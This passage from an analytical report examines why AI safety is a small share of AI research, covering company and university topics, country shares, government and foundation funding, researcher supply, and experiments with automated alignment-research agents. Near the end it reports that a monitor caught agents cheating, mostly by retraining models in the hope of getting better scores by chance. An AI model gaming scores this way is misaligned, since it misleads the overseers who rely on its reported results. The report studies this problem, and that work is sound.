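| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion and other effects on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for all of the universities' lead. Without those two topics, matching papers make up about 3.5% of company research and 3.2% of university research. The lead in medicine is unsurprising, since many universities have medical schools. Relative to their output, companies did twice as much work on accuracy as universities did, as one would expect if companies study faults that annoy customers.

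Both totals overstate how much safety research there is in these areas. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were about safety. The rest could include a paper on using a language model to summarise hospital records. Across all the areas, roughly two fifths of the matches were safety papers, and these made up about 2% of all the generative AI papers in the study. But the keywords also missed relevant work. For example, the medical list had "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient".

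The most striking gap is in research on how AI affects people's behaviour. Only 22 papers matched this topic, and none dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Families have already sued Character.ai, which offers chatbot companions, claiming that its "addictive" design encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Profit offers an obvious explanation for why companies avoid this subject. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has little reason to publish evidence that they can't stop. But universities avoided the subject too, and that motive can't explain why. Among papers on testing, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with models in use, and the proportion was similar for companies and universities.

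Universities may lack the data. Companies have records of what users ask and how models respond, and reports of things going wrong. An outside researcher can send questions to a public chatbot but can't see how one person's use of it changes over six months. Some of this data reaches the public. Anthropic built a tool, Clio, which summarises conversations with its Claude chatbot while protecting users' privacy. But Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app, not the customers of businesses that build products on Claude.

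Companies also publish reports on how criminals and propagandists misuse their models. Anthropic has described fraud by fake recruiters, malware development, and networks of automated accounts meant to influence politics. A search of research papers could easily miss such reports, so the 4% may be an underestimate of companies' interest in real-world harm. However, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* objects that the reports focus on users with bad intentions and leave out harm from ordinary commercial use.

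### Commerce, extreme risks or specialisation?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* attributes the neglect of AI in use to commercial interests and concern with extreme risks. Detailed records of harm could help people sue the company, and companies have brought their research teams closer to their product teams. Many people in AI safety also worry most about a future system that acts against human interests, so they look for danger inside the model rather than in how a business uses it. According to the paper, this view spread from companies to university centres in Berkeley and Stanford.

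The second cause, fear of a hostile AI system, has nothing to do with profit and could explain why universities have some of the same gaps, but it fits the companies' choices less well. If companies had chosen topics because of that fear, power-seeking and control should have been among the largest. Delaney and colleagues counted three company papers on power-seeking and none on control, compared with 31 on human feedback. Some of those 31 were about supervising systems more capable than people, so concern about extreme risks did play a part. Still, the companies mostly chose topics that would also help their current products.

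Specialisation might be a more innocent explanation, since a lot of effort would be wasted if everyone studied everything. It makes sense for companies to study alignment, because they can train large models and look inside them, and for universities to study law, medicine and inequality, because they employ experts in those fields. Delaney and colleagues likewise advise funders to consider which institutions are well placed to do a piece of research, and to support approaches that companies aren't already pursuing.

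Outside researchers can study some of the questions that companies leave out. A February 2026 study listed on the *All Publications* page of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested whether released models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google might have hesitated to publish that result itself.

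Specialisation can't explain the neglect of addiction, though. The companies hold the usage records, so they are the best placed to study it, and under a sensible division of labour they would do more of this research than anyone else. Specialisation doesn't explain the companies' interest in interpretability very well either. It is one of their favourite topics, even though Delaney and colleagues think universities could do a lot of that work because it doesn't require the largest models.

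### Fewer papers or different papers?

Companies' narrow focus mostly changes what safety papers are about and has little effect on how many there are, because a researcher who moves from model organisms to human feedback still writes safety papers.

If the five companies had covered high-risk uses at the universities' rate, they would have written about 26 more papers on them. If all of these had replaced AI papers outside safety, the safety share for the companies and universities in that study would have risen only from 13.6% to 14.1%. If they had replaced alignment papers, the share wouldn't have changed.

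The same is true of the topics in the pessimistic forecast. The three companies would have needed 27 more papers to bring model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design up to ten each, the number robustness had. The main machine-learning conferences accepted about 20,500 papers from 2022 to 2024, including 519 on safety. If the 27 had replaced non-safety papers there, safety's share would have risen from 2.5% to 2.7%.

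Studying a narrower range of safety questions can raise safety's measured share of AI research, depending on how safety is defined. If a company moves ten papers a year from fairness to the control of advanced models, the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count of safety papers should stay the same, because it includes both topics. A narrow count of safety papers would rise by ten, and a count of responsible AI papers would probably fall.

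Companies' narrow focus could reduce the total amount of safety research mainly where that research needs data only companies have. If a company neither studies how people use its chatbot nor lets outsiders see the records, some papers will never be written. The researchers who would have written them may study another safety question instead, or they may leave the field. But the effect would have to be very large to explain much of safety's low share. To reach a safety share of 20%, the companies and universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* would have needed about 410 more safety papers, nearly 20 times the number they wrote on how AI affects behaviour.

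## Other explanations for the small share

Companies' own papers cannot explain the low worldwide share of safety research, because companies write only a small part of AI research and devote a relatively large part of that to safety. Other possible causes have less to do with companies. Safety may be a small field because it is young, because governments and foundations have funded little of it, because universities reward other work, or because few people know how to do it. AI research may also include so much applied work that safety could never have been a large share of it.

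### Applied research in the total

ETO found that 32% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were about computer vision and 15% about robotics. Much of this work, such as a paper on spotting ripe fruit in photographs, has no obvious reason to deal with safety.

Leaving out all vision and robotics articles would cut the total from about 1.23 million to 645,000, assuming no article is about both. The 30,000 safety articles would then make up 4.7% of the total instead of 2.4%. Even that overstates the share, because the 30,000 still include safety articles about vision or robotics. Reaching 10% would require leaving out three quarters of all AI articles. Leaving out medical articles makes less difference, raising safety's share for 2019 to 2024 from 3.0% to only 3.4%.

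Applied research might explain why safety's share is 2.4% rather than nearly 5%, but the share is small by any reasonable count of AI research, and applied research can't explain that. It explains even less at the leading machine-learning conferences, which publish little applied work and where safety's share was 0.3% in 2019.

A share of 2% or 3% is not in itself a sign of commercial neglect, because the total volume of AI research is so large. Autonomy research, which covers self-driving technology and systems of cooperating machines, is of obvious commercial interest. According to ETO's Almanac, researchers published roughly 23,000 articles on it from 2019 to 2024, and Bosch, BMW and Honda are among the companies that published the most. Those articles make up a little over 1% of AI research, less than half of safety's share.

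### A young field

A field that began recently should have a small share that rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The conference figures fit this pattern, since safety's share grew 2.7-fold from 2023 to 2024, then 1.5-fold, then 1.4-fold.

The field's youth is a weak explanation for its small share, since a field can be young because nobody wanted to fund it earlier. Research on large language models grew by 886% and totaled 130,000 articles, which implies about 5,000 articles in 2019 and 51,000 in 2024 if it grew at a constant rate. The same method gives roughly 4,000 safety articles in 2019 and 17,000 in 2024. The two fields were similar in size in 2019, so being young didn't prevent faster growth.

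Commercial demand is one likely reason for the difference. Another is that from late 2022 anyone with a browser could use a chatbot, so a researcher in nearly any subject could write a paper about one.

### Safety's share by country

Comparing countries is a rough test of both the corporate explanation and the youth explanation. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists the ten countries with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Nine of them are also among the ten with the most AI articles, so their safety shares can be calculated. The last column shows how many times larger the share was in 2024 than in 2019.

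| Country | Safety articles | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% | 1.2 times |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% | 1.7 times |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% | 1.7 times |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% | 1.5 times |
| France | 1,159 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% | 1.9 times |
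| Italy | 1,047 | 2.5% | 176% | 70% | 1.6 times |
| Japan | 931 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% | 2.0 times |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% | 2.1 times |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 times |

The United States has the highest safety share in the table, three times China's. Authors in the United States contributed to 14% of AI articles and 21% of safety articles, compared with 25% and 12% for China and 10% and 4% for India. The United States is also home to most of the frontier companies, and companies write about a quarter of its AI publications, compared with 11.5% worldwide. This is the opposite of what we would expect if corporate dominance kept safety's share low.

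Countries differ in many ways besides their companies, so it is useful to compare each company with its own country. Nine companies are in both of the Emerging Technology Observatory's top-ten lists, for AI safety research and for AI research overall. In all nine, safety makes up a larger share of AI research than it does in the company's home country. Google (7.9%), Meta (7.1%) and Nvidia (5.1%) are above the US share of 4.5%, and Baidu (4.2%) is well above China's 1.5%.

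The comparison is a little unfair, because a company gets onto the safety list by publishing a lot about safety. State Grid, a Chinese electricity company with 1,834 AI articles, isn't on the list and may have published almost nothing on safety. Leading universities can also be well above their country's average, so high shares may be a feature of leading institutions generally. Tsinghua's safety share is 4.1%, about the same as Baidu's, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences has a share of only 1.9%.

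The data fit the youth explanation better. The three countries with the lowest shares had the largest percentage increases, and the United States, which had the highest share, had the smallest. India's growth of 1,481% started from a small base, about 65 articles in 2019 if growth was steady. Its yearly output reached about 1,000 articles in 2024, while U.S. output rose from about 1,500 to 2,500, so India's output grew by almost as many articles as that of the United States.

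Several other things could produce these differences:

- Chinese researchers do relatively more work on vision and robotics than American ones. This can't be the whole reason, because two thirds of China's AI articles would have to be left out to raise its safety share to 4.5%. Medicine points the other way, since American authors have a larger part of medical AI research (21%) than Chinese authors (15%).
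- The figures leave out work published only in Chinese, which may contain relatively more safety research or less.
- ETO's American staff labelled the examples that trained the safety classifier, and it may recognise their vocabulary better than other people's.
- Many articles lack information about where their authors work.

The last problem is serious. For 2018 to 2023, the Emerging Technology Observatory credited American authors with 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500. The current figure, for 2019 to 2024, is 11,829. American safety research grew by 66%, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total, and changes to the database must explain the drop. A revision of this size wouldn't erase the gap between the United States and China, but it might erase smaller differences in the table.

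Corporate influence also crosses borders. If American companies determine which research topics are popular worldwide, they could hold down the safety share in India as easily as in California, and a comparison of countries would not show this effect. The comparison is, however, evidence against the simpler idea that safety research does badly wherever companies are strong.

### Public money

Economists usually recommend public money for research that companies underfund. Governments have no AI product to sell, so if they didn't fill the gap, profit can't be the only reason it exists. Public and non-profit bodies also funded more of the AI conference papers in the sample that Gnewuch and Ruas studied (51%) than companies did (10%). If safety's share of the papers funded by public and non-profit bodies rose by one percentage point, its share of all the papers would rise by about 0.5 points.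 The same rise among company-funded papers would add about 0.1 points.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds safety research. Its budget is £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to DSIT (2025), the British science ministry. UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute's £240 million for those four years is 15% of that amount. The true proportion is lower because the research funder also spends money on AI through its other programmes, although some of its AI grants will go to safety.

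American figures are much lower. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of university science, planned to spend $636 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The document mentions explainability and robustness but gives no separate figure for safety. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for $655 million.

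NSF had a programme devoted to safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it now lists as archived. It announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme, equal to 1.7% of the 2024 AI budget. Not all of that was public money, because Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had recommended a $5 million grant to support the programme. NSF's ordinary AI grants can also pay for safety research, so its total spending on safety was certainly higher.

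The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Its budget is $11 million, and NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a request to raise it to $28 million for 2027. That would be about 4% of the amount NSF is seeking for AI. NIST says the increase would speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad, so not all of it would go to safety.

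Most of this evidence is too recent to explain the low share from 2019 to 2024. It also can't explain the differences between countries, since Britain now spends far more on safety relative to its AI research than the United States does, but had a lower safety share during the earlier period. Still, the public effort was small even in 2026, after safety had become a political issue, and it is unlikely to have been larger before.

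### Foundations and the backing of conference papers

Foundations give more money to safety than these governments do. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

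Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose estimated giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is nearly three times NSF's entire request for AI, but it double-counts some money that one funder gives through another. It also includes grants for policy work and courses, and many grants will be spent over several years.

According to a July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

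If lack of money has been holding safety research back, its share of AI research should rise noticeably over the next few years, though any effect may take a while to appear. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from 323 documented events, reports that money and research attention seldom change at the same time, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

Past grants had little effect on safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences. In the 2026 count of those papers, 120 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 (5%) credited Open Philanthropy, and ten credited the next most credited funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Without the 120 papers that credited Open Philanthropy, safety's share of all papers over the period would have been 4.0% instead of 4.2%.

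Most of the growth came from papers with no link to the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on the count's list. About 600 papers had such a link, but their share of the total fell from about a third before 2026 to 16% in 2026.

A paper with no such link may still have been well funded. The list covers safety organisations, so a professor with an ordinary grant from a national science agency wouldn't appear on it.

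Still, a falling share of linked papers is to be expected if safety is becoming a normal research topic in machine learning. Foundations and companies may have helped start that process, for example by paying for early papers that others then followed, but they did not pay directly for most of the later work.

### What universities reward

Academics need to publish, which is easier on problems that have a benchmark, a standard test on which a new method can beat an old one. Many safety questions have no such test. Nobody can easily check whether a model is hiding what it knows, or whether a method for supervising systems smarter than people would work. If this puts researchers off, we would expect universities to avoid the least well-defined questions and concentrate on those with measurable results.

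Four topics account for 73% of the conference papers: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, and red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational choice would mean for an AI system, has 27 papers in eight years.

Most of these papers come from outside the frontier companies, so they can help show whether profit motives affect which safety topics companies study. If companies neglect some topics because they are unprofitable, universities should neglect those topics less. The next table compares the conference papers with the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, combining some topics to make the categories more comparable.

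| Topic | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 11% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 1.9% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The two profiles are broadly similar, and the conferences have almost no papers on model organisms or control. Profit can't be why university researchers rarely study these topics. The categories don't match exactly, though, and a conference paper on a model deliberately trained to deceive might be counted under deception instead of model organisms. Some of this research also appears mainly on blogs and as preprints.

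Ill-defined problems don't fully explain the small share either, because experiments on control and model organisms can produce good measurements. Cost and access may matter more. In 2026, NSF and DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced AI Forge, a programme to fund university-led work on interpretability, control and robustness. The agencies say many AI problems that matter for national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial uses. DARPA's programme manager adds that the work needs both massive scale and deep research, which a company or university would struggle to combine alone.

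This supports the profit explanation and the university explanation together, because companies have the computing power but little reason to do the work, while universities have reason to do it but little computing power. AI Forge is too new to test the idea. In late August 2026, it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA plans AI Forge projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year.

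Published safety research doesn't seem to be at an academic disadvantage. In all nine countries in the earlier table, the average safety article has more citations than the average AI article, even though safety articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect them. The averages are 48 and 34 in the United States, 36 and 22 in China, and 13 and 11 in India. However, a few famous papers may raise these averages, and citation counts leave out safety papers that reviewers rejected or that researchers never wrote because they expected a rejection.

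### Too few researchers?

People who fund and do safety research often say that a shortage of people limits the field. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment and that there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Both sources have reasons to say so, since Coefficient Giving is recruiting and the paper presents a substitute for human labour.

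Applications for grants suggest the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, backed by governments, foundations and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, that gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about 7.5% succeeded. Four more projects in Canada joined with $1 million of funding, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). A smaller fund for research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund.

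Both could be true if the scarce people are those who can lead a project or supervise newcomers. Hundreds of researchers may be willing to work on alignment while few can judge which proposals are good. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on how much more it can do. New institutions also hire from the same small group. The British institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

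The conference figures suggest that a shortage of specialists isn't holding down the number of safety papers, because other researchers can write them too. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led more safety papers than any other organisation on the list, but its 48 papers are 2% of the total. Most authors in 2026 had no detectable link to such a programme. Training and mentors probably affect which questions people study, and how well, more than how many papers they publish.

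### Research by AI agents

If people are scarce, AI agents might do some of the work. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested this on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the results. They could work for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the models on several benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged their general abilities.

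The best method reduced the fault in all ten cases, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, excluding the chips used for training. In an earlier experiment on using a weak model to train a stronger one, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a cost of $22 an hour, including training.

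The contest favoured the agents because they could test and improve their ideas, whereas the researchers did not revise theirs after submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably played some part. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers' proposals, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one.

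A more demanding test used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This correction closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

The agents in these experiments ease the shortage for problems that already have a good test. Human researchers already prefer such problems, so agents may add most where the need is smallest. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. When a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents have no score to improve until someone builds one.

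Agents also need watching. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but a mistake or a trick could go unnoticed where no reliable test exists. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that agents could also help with this problem by running experiments on better ways to evaluate research. That would work only if people could trust the experiments.

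Each of the 1,601 attempts included a short paper describing the method, so this one project produced more papers than the 999 on safety that two leading conferences accepted in 2026. Many were near-copies, and 98% of the attempts on sycophancy used the same published technique. If agents start submitting papers in large numbers, the safety share will become a much poorer measure of how much safety research is done.

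Agents can do capabilities research as well as safety research, so they won't necessarily raise safety's share. If they doubled safety papers at the main conferences and tripled other papers, safety's share would fall from 8.3% to 5.7%. If they tripled safety papers and doubled the rest, it would rise to 12%. Chen and colleagues worry about the first outcome because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and the hardest safety failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.
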